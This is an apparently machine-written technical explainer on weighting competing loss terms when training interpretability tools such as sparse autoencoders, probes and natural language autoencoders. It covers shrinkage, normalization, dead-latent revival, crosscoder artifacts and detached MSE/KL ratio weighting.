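# Balancing competing loss terms when training auxiliary models of network internals

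## Auxiliary models and why their losses have several terms

In mechanistic interpretability, an auxiliary model is a model that researchers train to describe, reconstruct or read the internals of another network, the target model, which is usually a large language model. The auxiliary model can be as small as a single list of weights or as large as two language models. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says the field exists because people design the procedure by which a network learns, but not what it learns.

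All of these tools work on activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, this vector has 2,304 unlabeled entries. To train a tool that interprets such vectors, researchers define a loss, a number that is large when the tool does badly, and adjust the tool's parameters step by step to reduce it. The loss therefore has to include everything they want from the tool.

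### Three kinds of tool

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned directions. Its encoder turns the activation x into a long list of strengths h, nearly all of them zero. Each place in the list is a latent, with its own direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂. In the standard version that Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, sets out, the two steps are

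h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)  and  x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. An activation goes in and an approximate copy comes out, so the copy itself is of little interest; people use the short list of active latents in the middle. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave their SAEs 73,728 latents for the 2,304 entries of a Gemma-2-2B activation, and trained versions with 80 to 320 latents active at a time. The hope rests on the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more concepts than it has entries, each as a direction, and uses only a few at once. If so, a sparse rewriting might recover the concepts.

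The basic loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, or MSE when averaged. The second is L1, the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a loss weight λ. The aim is to keep L0, the number of active latents, small, but L0 changes in jumps and provides no gradient for training, so the loss uses L1, which falls smoothly as the strengths shrink. Other designs, such as the TopK SAE, don't need this penalty. A TopK SAE enforces sparsity in its architecture by keeping the K largest strengths and setting the rest to zero, so its loss can be MSE alone. Many SAEs also add a term meant to keep every latent in use. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes this term in the general SAE loss, with its own weight.

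A probe is a small classifier for one property that the researcher picks in advance. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a user's prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Their simplest probe multiplies each token's activation by a learned vector w, averages the results over the prompt, adds an offset, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A basic probe like this has only one loss term, binary cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A confident mistake therefore raises the loss far more than a hesitant one. Probes need little extra compute because the target model has already computed the activations, and this work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

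Text verbalizers are language models that take an activation where a word would normally go and describe it in prose. One variety, the activation oracle, also takes a question. Oracles learn from questions with known answers, using the usual language-model loss on the words of the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among their known faults. The other variety needs no questions and is part of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and a second language model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. The loss is the squared error between the original and rebuilt vectors. Reconstruction quality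 is usually reported as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. In one example of an NLA's output, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the text for the line break already mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme.

### Four things people want

Fidelity to the activation is the easiest property to put in a loss, because MSE measures it directly. But MSE penalizes errors of the same size equally in every direction, whether or not the later layers of the target model use that direction.

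To measure fidelity to the target model's output, the researcher replaces the original activation with the reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and compares the model's next-token predictions with its original ones. KL divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they match. A related measure is the rise in cross-entropy, which is how much worse the model gets at predicting the actual next token. Karvonen calls this rise the primary test of an SAE and explains why training benefits from fidelity to both the activation and the output. MSE alone takes no account of what matters for prediction, and training on KL alone lets the reconstruction drift away from the activation, because several quite different activations can lead the model to much the same prediction.

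There is no formula for legibility, so researchers use proxies, such as few active latents for an SAE or fluent text for a verbalizer. High fidelity doesn't guarantee legibility. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in their reconstruction loss constrains the text to be readable, and in some early runs without a supervised warm-up, the text became garbled while FVE rose. The proxies can also mislead. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with key parts fixed at or near random values, and these scored 0.87 on an automated test of how interpretable the latents are, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

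Individual claims in an explanation should also be true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source sentence explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA's explanation of the resulting activation contained the words "his actual full name is Kristopher Ellis", followed by two other names, and all three were wrong. A reader would still learn correctly that the passage gives someone's real name. The same pattern held across four publicly released NLAs. A separate language model could use their explanations to pick the true continuation of the source text out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time, yet more than 75% of the assertions in those explanations had no support in the source or contradicted it.

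Each SAE latent is also a kind of hypothesis that the network uses a certain direction for something. Testing such hypotheses requires knowing the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of their two set-ups, where some directions occur far more often than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a larger test, with 16,384 directions that could be correlated or nested, and found that ranking the designs by reconstruction nearly reversed their ranking by latent quality. Artificial data leaves out much of what happens in a real network, but it was built to satisfy the assumption SAEs rest on, so their failures here are hard to blame on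 the data.

For probes, the doubtful claim is usually causal. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, not that the target model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this directly by using an SAE to break activations into latents, then comparing the latents that a probe relies on with those that most affect the model's choice between "true" and "false". Disturbing the latents that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Disturbing a smaller set that the two groups shared changed both.

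### The loss weight as an exchange rate

Since an auxiliary model can have one of these properties without the others, training losses combine several terms, usually as a weighted sum, A + λB. Each step of gradient descent computes the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. The gradient of the weighted sum is ∇A + λ∇B, so each parameter's update adds a contribution from A to one from B, and λ scales the contribution from B.

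The terms have different units. MSE is measured in squared units of activation, L1 in units of activation, and KL divergence in units of information. In a loss of the form A + λB, the weight λ converts units of B into units of A, so a change that lowers B by one unit is worth making if it raises A by less than λ units. If A is MSE and B is L1, a λ of 2 means accepting up to two units of squared error for each unit of L1 removed. Whether that is a lot of error depends on how large the activations are, so a λ of 2 does not mean that sparsity matters twice as much as accuracy.

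For example, suppose an activation has length 3 along a single direction, and one latent with strength h has to reproduce it. The loss is (3 − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = 3 − λ/2 for λ up to 6.

| λ | Best strength h (also the L1 term) | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 9 |

(The penalty drags the strength below its correct value of 3, an effect known as shrinkage.)

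Each row is a point on the trade-off front, often called the Pareto front, which is the set of results where no term can improve without another getting worse. In the toy case, if A is the squared error and B is the L1 term, the front is the curve A = (3 − B)². At B = 2 its slope is −2, and the weight that produced this point was 2.

The same relation holds at any smooth minimum of A + λB. The total gradient there is zero, so ∇A = −λ∇B. Any small step d in the parameters changes A by ∇A·d, which equals −λ∇B·d, or −λ times the change in B. Along the front, A therefore rises by λ for every unit by which B falls. *Multi-objective least-squares*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Boyd and Lall, shows this graphically. With B on the horizontal axis and A on the vertical, all results with the same weighted sum lie on a line of slope −λ, and the best result is the point where the lowest such line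 touches the achievable region.

Choosing λ sets a slope, and the point where the front has that slope depends on the front's shape, which nobody knows before training. A researcher who wants 50 active latents therefore has to train with several values of λ and see which comes closest.

The correspondence also has gaps. L1 has a kink at zero, where the gradient argument fails, and in the toy case every λ from 6 upward gives the same answer, h = 0. Boyd and Lall note that for least-squares problems, varying the weight from zero to infinity traces the whole front. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Peitz and Hotegni (2024) show in *Multi-objective Deep Learning* that when the front has a dent, several points can share one slope, so the weight no longer determines a single result, and minimizing a weighted sum cannot reach points inside the dent. One alternative they describe is to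 cap every loss but one and minimize the remaining one.

### Agreeing and opposed terms

How much the choice of λ matters depends on how the terms relate. *Aligned Multi Objective Optimization* (Efroni, Kretzu and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which one setting of the parameters minimizes all the terms at once. The front is then a single point. Any positive weights lead to it if training converges, and the weights affect only how fast. In one of the paper's examples, the first loss is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, and the second loss is the reverse. Descent on either loss alone is slow along its flat direction, while an equal mix is steep in both directions and converges quickly. But equal weights aren't always fastest. When one loss out of many is well shaped and the others are all flat in the same directions, averaging dilutes the well-shaped loss, and the paper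 shows that using it alone is faster.

A perfect reconstruction brings two measures of fidelity, MSE and KL divergence, to zero. A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs perfectly, though, and the two terms can be lowest with different errors left in, which is why Karvonen found that neither could simply replace the other. But reducing one generally reduces the other, so a researcher who gets the weight between them somewhat wrong still ends up with a faithful reconstruction.

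Reconstruction and sparsity conflict. The L1 penalty is lowest when every latent is off, but the decoder can then output only its fixed offset, which is at best the mean activation and gives an FVE of 0. Because the two terms have no shared minimum, changing the sparsity weight λ changes the model that training produces, not just how quickly training gets there. Rules that equalize the sizes of the two terms or of their gradients also lead to a point on the Pareto front, but that point is determined by the units and the rule rather than by how useful the resulting model is.

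Rules of this kind compute the weight from the losses themselves during training, and usually detach it, which means treating the computed number as a constant so that no gradient flows through it. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, a detached weight that brings a KL term to the size of the MSE takes one line:

`alpha = (mse / (kl + 1e-8)).detach()`

NLAs also use KL divergence, but to keep the verbalizer's text readable. It measures how far the verbalizer has moved from where it was after supervised warm-up, and keeping this distance small can conflict with reconstruction. Probes and oracles train on labelled answers, which check whether their claims are true, but only on the training examples. SAEs and NLAs have no loss term for truth.

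| Tool | Term in the loss | What the term stands in for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | MSE | Fidelity to the activation |
| | L1, or a fixed limit on active latents | Legibility |
| | KL divergence between the target model's predictions (optional) | Fidelity to the target model's output |
| | Auxiliary loss (optional) | Every latent in use |
| Probe | Binary cross-entropy | Agreement with the labels |
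| Activation oracle | Cross-entropy on known answers | Correct answers about the activation |
| Natural language autoencoder | MSE of the rebuilt activation | Information carried by the text |
| | KL divergence from the warmed-up verbalizer | Readable text |

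## Fixed coefficients and the scale of each loss

The plainest way to weight loss terms is to keep the weights constant throughout training, as the standard SAE loss does with λ. (Some methods instead adjust λ during training until L0 reaches a target.)

### One latent and one penalty

The earlier example with one latent becomes simpler still if the activation is 1 instead of 3. Call the latent's strength, or code, f, which cannot be negative. Its direction has length 1, so the reconstruction is also f. The reconstruction loss is R = (1 − f)², the sparsity loss is S = f, and the total is

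L = R + λS = (1 − f)² + λf.

The slope of L is −2(1 − f) + λ, which is zero at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, L is lowest at f = 0.8. The total loss there is 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.36, compared with 0.40 for perfect reconstruction at f = 1.

Lowering the activation from 1 to 0.8 made the reconstruction worse and the description no sparser, since one latent is active in both cases. The loss fell only because L1 measures how strongly latents activate rather than how many are active (L0).

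If the true strength is c instead of 1, the best code is c − λ/2, or zero when c is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 5 becomes 4.8, a strength of 1 becomes 0.8, and a strength of 0.15 becomes 0. The penalty sets weak latents to zero, as intended, but it also subtracts 0.2 from every other latent. In this simple case the shrinkage doesn't depend on how often the latent is active, because a latent active on one token in a thousand contributes a thousandth as much to both terms. In a real SAE the latents overlap, so the shrinkage is less uniform.

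### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

To measure shrinkage, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the single factor that would most reduce the squared error if it multiplied all of an SAE's reconstructions. The inverse of that factor is

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x],

where E means the average over many activations. A γ of 1 means no shrinkage. In the one-latent example, γ is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8.

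Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x would be simpler but would overstate the problem, because a reconstruction that misses part of an activation is shorter than the original even if everything it captures has the right size. For example, if γ is 1 and the squared error is a quarter of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction is about 87% as long as the activation (√0.75).

Standard SAEs had a γ below 1 on the one-layer language model GELU-1L and on Pythia-2.8B, and γ fell further as λ rose. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports a loss of magnitude of up to about 25% on Pythia 70M for SAEs with around 22 active latents.

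One way to correct the shrinkage is to rescale the strengths after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this by freezing the directions of a trained SAE and learning a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but fidelity to the target model's output improved only a little and remained far below that of the SAE design they were proposing. The L1 penalty had evidently also made the learned directions worse, which rescaling can't correct.

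The gated SAE splits the encoder's work in two. A gate decides which latents are active, and a second path estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, and it acts on the gate's score before the on/off switch because the switch has no usable gradient. A third loss term, the squared error of a reconstruction decoded from the positive scores, keeps those scores informative. The decoder is detached in this term, so the term helps to train the gate without affecting the decoder's directions. Performance fell when the researchers let this term update the decoder.

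Gated SAEs had a γ close to 1. They typically needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs to reach the same fidelity to the output. The extra decoding increases the compute per training step by up to 50%, so the comparison gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. Raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

### The same λ in different units

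The result f = 0.8 depends on the activation being 1. If the activation is 10 times larger, the squared error for the same relative error grows 100-fold, while L1 grows only 10-fold. A λ of 0.4 still subtracts 0.2, but that is now 2% of the strength instead of 20%. It also removes fewer latents, because their strengths have all grown tenfold while the cut-off is still 0.2. Restoring the old balance requires a λ of 4. Activations usually grow from the early layers of a language model to the late ones, so a λ that suits an early layer tends to give too little sparsity in later layers.

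The effect of λ also depends on the exact form of the loss. Chaudhry and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so a λ of 0.4 gives a code of 0.6. Some implementations average the squared error over the entries of the activation instead of summing it. For Gemma-2-2B, this divides the error by 2,304 and so makes the same λ 2,304 times as strong. A published λ therefore means little without the full loss and the scale of the activations.

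One remedy is to divide all activations from a layer by a constant, such as their typical length, before training. Multiplying the reconstructions by the same constant restores the original units. Chaudhry and colleagues instead scaled each token's activation to length 1. They kept most of their settings when moving from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters, and retuned only the sparsity weight. Normalization can't remove the need for this retuning, because it standardizes the units but not the shape of the trade-off front.

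Normalizing only the squared error creates a new problem because the sparsity penalty then becomes stronger in layers with larger activations. Some SAE code does this by dividing the squared error by the variance of the activations and leaving L1 as it is. When activations grow tenfold, the divided error stays the same but L1 grows tenfold. The table shows how much of a latent's strength remains with λ = 0.4, using c² in place of the variance because the two grow at the same rate.

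| Loss | Strength kept at c = 1 | Strength kept at c = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (c − f)² + λf | 80% | 98% |
| (c − f)²/c² + λf | 80% | 0% |
| (1 − f)² + λf, after dividing the activation by c | 80% | 80% |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided the error by the mean squared length of the activations when they trained standard SAEs on two larger models, hoping that their settings would transfer better. They also tried several values of λ at every site, so their comparisons don't rely on one λ working everywhere. Another option is to use the length of the error instead of its square. Both terms are then in units of activation, so scaling the activations doesn't change the balance between them.

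An SAE can lower its L1 penalty without becoming sparser. If it makes a latent's strength 100 times smaller and its decoder direction 100 times longer, the reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but that latent's L1 penalty falls 100-fold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. The alternative is to multiply each strength by the length of its direction, which gives the penalty λ Σ fⱼ‖dⱼ‖. This penalty adds up the sizes of the latents' contributions to the reconstruction, so rescaling can't lower it.

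### Weights inside a term

Even with λ fixed, the standard loss contains a second set of weights, which all equal 1 but can be changed. The L1 term weights all latents equally, and the squared error does the same for all entries of the activation.

Chaudhry and colleagues changed the first in their adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE), whose loss is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢhᵢ + λ₂‖h‖².

Each latent i has its own weight wᵢ, which depends on a running average of its strength, h̄ᵢ, over past training batches. With the settings used on Llama, the weight is

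wᵢ = √(h̄_ref / h̄ᵢ), limited to the range from 0.01 to 10,

where h̄_ref is the mean of the running averages of the most active 5% of latents. A latent with four times the reference average gets a weight of 0.5, one with a quarter of it gets 2, and one with a hundredth gets 10. In the one-latent example with λ = 0.4, these weights would give codes of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.

Adaptive weights, an idea from statistics, penalize latents lightly if they have proved useful, which reduces shrinkage, and heavily if their usefulness is doubtful. But a latent that is inactive early in training tends to stay inactive, because its weight rises as its average activation falls. Training therefore starts with equal weights and phases in the adaptive ones. The squared penalty, λ₂‖h‖², deals with latents that have nearly the same direction. The L1 penalty is the same however these latents share the reconstruction,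 so small changes in the activation being reconstructed can switch which latent is active. The squared penalty is lowest when they share it evenly, which makes the solution more stable.

The table compares AEN-SAEs with TopK SAEs. A dead latent is one that is never active.

| Target model | Active latents (target) | Dead latents, AEN / TopK | Variance explained, AEN / TopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
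| Pythia 70M | 16 | 6.6% / 2.3% | 0.63 / 0.68 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 1.3% / 13.9% | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 3.1% / 12.0% | 0.85 / 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 55.4% / 88.0% | 0.20 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 39.3% / 80.3% | 0.47 / 0.66 |

The AEN-SAEs kept more latents in use than the TopK SAEs in every setting except the sparsest Pythia one. They always explained less variance, and the loss of fidelity was severe on Llama at 32 active latents. The comparison also disadvantages TopK, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained all the SAEs without the auxiliary losses that normally keep TopK latents alive. The AEN-SAEs still showed shrinkage. At 128 active latents on Pythia, the AEN-SAE scored 0.88 and TopK scored 0.95 on a measure where higher is better. This is consistent with the formula, which gives every latent outside the most active 5% a weight of at least 1 because the reference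 level comes from that 5%.

The paper also contradicts itself about why more latents survive. In one place it attributes this to heavier penalties on highly active latents, but its formula gives those latents the lightest penalties. The squared penalty alone gave dense, poorly conditioned codes on Pythia, and the adaptive weights alone often made training collapse, so both additions seem necessary.

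Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, weight the reconstruction error instead. They start from a form of shrinkage that occurs without any L1 penalty. Suppose an activation with two entries encodes three concepts with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first entry holds the first concept, and the second entry holds the second concept minus the third, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that has learned the correct directions returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the second concept, originally the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third gets a strength of zero. Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery is possible in the limit where concepts are so rare that two almost never occur together.

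The weighted SAE (WSAE) multiplies the error in each entry by a weight before squaring it, with smaller weights for entries that mix many concepts. Because the mixing can't be observed directly, WSAE uses variance as a proxy, on the theory that an entry devoted to one concept varies more. The weight is sᵢ^α, where sᵢ is the variance of entry i and α is a chosen constant.

They tested this on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. One language model described each latent from the text that activated it most, and another used the description to predict whether other text would activate it. With α = 1, prediction accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and by 0.8 to 6.9 points in individual layers. With α = 0.5, the average gain was about 1.4 points, but two of the later layers did better than with α = 1, so the best setting depends on the layer. On synthetic data, the weighted SAEs reconstructed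 the activations about as well as ordinary ones.

Gains of this size are hard to interpret, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on a similar automatic measure. The weighting rule also makes the loss more sensitive to units. Doubling all the values in one entry normally multiplies its squared error by 4. With α = 1, it also multiplies the variance, and therefore the weight, by 4. The loss squares the weight, so the entry's contribution grows by a factor of 64.

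### Terms that revive dead latents

Dead latents are a problem for every design in this section. In a standard SAE, a latent whose ReLU input is negative has a strength of zero, and small changes to its encoder leave it at zero. If this happens on every token, the latent gets no gradient and can't recover. In a TopK SAE, a latent that never makes the top K also gets no gradient and can't recover.

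One remedy is resampling, which periodically reinitializes dead latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used it but found that it raised both L0 and fidelity to the output, which made values of λ harder to compare. They found little pattern to which runs ended up with many dead latents.

The other remedy is an extra loss term. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes a common version that tries to reconstruct the active latents' leftover error using only dead latents, typically 512 of them. The loss includes any error that still remains, with a weight of 1/32. This gives dead latents a gradient toward reconstructing what the active ones missed. The weight needs less care than λ because the extra term measures error in the same units as the main reconstruction term, and its goal is compatible with better reconstruction.

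That version requires a second pass through the decoder, which takes little compute when the decoder is a matrix. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), however, the decoder is a language model. An encoder reads activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 latents for each token. The decoder receives only these latents and predicts the text that comes next. After training on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the latents were dead.

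Their cheaper term leaves the decoder out. It considers only latents that haven't been among the top 16 for any of the last million tokens. For each activation a, it picks the 500 of these whose encoder directions Wᵢ have the largest dot product with a, and adds

−(ε/500) Σ Wᵢ · a, with ε = 0.0001,

to the loss. The gradient for each chosen direction is a tiny negative multiple of a, so a step of gradient descent moves the direction slightly toward the activation. After enough steps the latent enters the top 16, drops out of the term, and learns from the main loss like any other. The term can therefore be very weak and still work, and Huang and colleagues found that training was not very sensitive to ε or to the number of latents chosen.

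With this term, more than 90% of latents stayed active. Without it, between 36 and 72 million training tokens, automatic interpretability scores levelled off and the latents became worse at detecting user attributes such as marital status, whereas with it both measures kept rising over that range and began to flatten only after about 100 million tokens. Two methods without an extra loss term failed: giving all encoder directions the same length, and starting with many active latents and gradually reducing the number.

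### Latents that only looked exclusive to one model

The choice of sparsity penalty can also lead researchers to a false conclusion about the target model. Minder and colleagues found a case of this in crosscoders, which are SAEs that describe two models at once. They compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B with the version that Google had fine-tuned for chat. Each latent in a crosscoder has one strength, fⱼ, and two decoder directions, one for each model. The original crosscoder loss adds the reconstruction errors for both models to the penalty

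μ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖),

where μ plays the part of λ. If a latent's base direction has almost no length, the natural reading is that the concept is new and came from chat training. An L1 crosscoder trained on activations from layer 13 had 3,176 of these "chat-only" latents.

Shrinkage can produce such a latent from a concept that both models have. In the one-latent example with λ = 0.4, suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's. The penalty reduces each contribution by up to 0.2, which leaves 0.8 and 0. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's contribution becomes part of the reconstruction error.

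The second route doesn't require any difference in strength. One shared latent with strength f has an L1 penalty of f(‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖). Two separate latents with strength f, one for each model, have the same total penalty, f‖d(base)‖ + f‖d(chat)‖, and reconstruct the activations equally well. The L1 loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, although the L0 count would be one in the first case and two in the second. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

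To find the false cases, they calculated how much of each chat-only latent, if any, would best help explain the base model's reconstruction error, where shrinkage would show up. They did the same for the base model's reconstruction, where decoupling would show up. They then divided each result by the same figure for the chat model. They counted a latent as truly specific to the chat model if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction, and most of the 3,176 latents did not meet both thresholds.

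They then trained a crosscoder without an L1 penalty, using BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest strengths across a batch. This fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets the number vary between tokens. Both crosscoders had an L0 of about 100. Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. Among its 3,176 most chat-specific latents, ranked by direction length, more passed than in the L1 crosscoder at every cut-off the researchers used.

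A causal test led to the same conclusion. The researchers added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They ranked the 3,176 latents by the relative lengths of their two directions. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response and the bottom half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. With all latents, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured the difference between the models about as well as BatchTopK, but the relative lengths of its directions did not show which latents were responsible.

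Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in L1 crosscoders that other researchers had trained, though all of the models were small. BatchTopK also has a bias, because it ranks latents by their combined size in both models. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model therefore ranks above a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. A variant that selected latents separately for each model found more chat-only latents, but decoupling was also more common among them, and the number that passed the test did not rise.

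## Rescaling one loss to match another with a detached ratio

Researchers have to retune a fixed coefficient whenever the scale of the losses changes. This is especially inconvenient when an SAE trains on both MSE and KL divergence, because the MSE can be hundreds of times larger than the KL divergence, and the ratio varies between layers. They can instead recompute the coefficient from the losses at every step so that the weighted KL term always equals the MSE.

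### End-to-end training with hand-set weights

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the target model's output without changing the model. Their first loss was the KL divergence plus an L1 penalty, with no MSE term.

Training on KL alone leaves the length of the reconstructions and the choice of latents largely undetermined. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, these SAEs produced reconstructions that were on average only 31% as long as the original activations (excluding the first token of each text), compared with 92% for ordinary SAEs that raised the model's cross-entropy by the same amount. The shorter reconstructions could still work because the model's later layers rescale activations to a standard size before using them. Two runs with different random seeds also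 learned quite different latents, so there must be many sets of latents that give much the same output.

A second version adds the squared error in the activations of all the later layers, multiplied by a coefficient β divided evenly among those layers. The loss still leaves out the error at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can drop parts of the activation that the model doesn't use. Before layer 10, for example, GPT-2's activations vary along one direction that hardly affects predictions. Replacing the values along this direction with values from other texts, except at the first token, gave a KL divergence of 0.01. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents in a cluster pointing away from this direction, while the end-to-end SAE had 2.

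With the same number of active latents (between 50 and 300), both versions raised cross-entropy less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. The second version also learned similar latents from different seeds and kept the activations in later layers about as close to the originals as ordinary SAEs did. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

Braun and colleagues set the weights by hand, multiplying the KL term by 0.5 and using a β of 2.5 for layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 for layer 10. They say the coefficients are difficult to tune and think other values would probably work better. Each change to the reconstruction loss also required a different sparsity coefficient λ. The table gives the λ that produced roughly the same L0 with each loss.

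| Layer | L0 | λ with MSE | λ with KL | λ with KL and later-layer MSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18–19 | 4 | 1.5 | 35 |
| 6 | 37–43 | 6 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 62–75 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Going from the ordinary loss to the combined one meant multiplying λ by about 8 at layer 6 and dividing it by almost 6 at layer 10.

### A ratio recomputed for every batch

Karvonen avoids this retuning and most of the extra training time. The SAE first trains on MSE in the usual way, with a sparsity penalty if its design needs one. For the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5–10% of a typical training run, the reconstruction loss becomes

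L = 0.5 × (MSE + α × KL), with α = MSE / KL.

The code recomputes α for each batch and detaches it. It adds 10⁻⁸ to the KL divergence in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The MSE is the error at the SAE's own layer, a term that Braun and colleagues left out.

Suppose a batch has an MSE of 2.0 and a KL divergence of 0.01. Then α is 200, the weighted KL term is 2.0, and the total is 0.5 × (2.0 + 2.0) = 2.0, the same as the loss with MSE alone. If the next batch has an MSE of 1.8 and a KL divergence of 0.012, α drops to 150 and the total is 1.8.

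Keeping the total at its old scale matters because the researcher chose the sparsity weight, the weights of any other auxiliary losses and the learning rate for a loss of that size. Karvonen found that MSE was between 50 and 1,000 times the KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalized. With a fixed α of 200, the weighted KL term would be four times the MSE at a ratio of 50, and the total would be 2.5 times its old value. At a ratio of 1,000, the total would be 0.6 times its old value. The same sparsity penalty would therefore be about four times weaker, relative to the reconstruction loss, at a ratio of 50 than at 1,000.

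The rule matches the values of the losses, but training depends on their gradients, and a large loss can have a small gradient. *D2ML* (2026) reports a network trained on three kinds of drug-screening data, where one kind accounted for 82.2% of the total loss but only 14.5% of the summed gradient sizes in the shared part of the network. In a second run, the researchers multiplied each loss by G/L, where L was its average over the previous epoch (a full pass through the data) and G was the geometric mean of the three averages. This reduced the dominant loss to 33.8% of the total. But a smaller weight also shrinks a loss's gradient, so applying these weights to the first network would have pushed the dominant loss's gradient share below 14.5%.

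Sparsity penalties therefore may not transfer exactly. Karvonen expected them to, but saw L0 drift somewhat and added a simple rule that adjusts the L1 weight during training. The drift might also have occurred because the activations were no longer shuffled.

### What the ratio optimizes

Since α counts as a constant, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = 0.5 × (∇MSE + (MSE/KL) ∇KL).

Taking out a factor of MSE leaves ∇MSE/MSE + ∇KL/KL in the brackets. The gradient of log x is ∇x/x, so

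∇L = 0.5 × MSE × (∇log MSE + ∇log KL).

A small change in log x corresponds to a percentage change in x, so a 1% cut in MSE counts as much as a 1% cut in KL divergence. In the example batch, 1% of the MSE is 0.02 and 1% of the KL divergence is 0.0001. Their weights in the loss are 0.5 and 100, so either cut reduces the weighted loss by 0.01. A step that lowers KL by 10% and raises MSE by 5% therefore counts as progress.

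The two logarithms add up to log(MSE × KL), so each step moves downhill on the product of the two losses. The factor of MSE in front affects only the size of the step. Units no longer matter either, because measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats makes it 1.44 times larger and α 1.44 times smaller.

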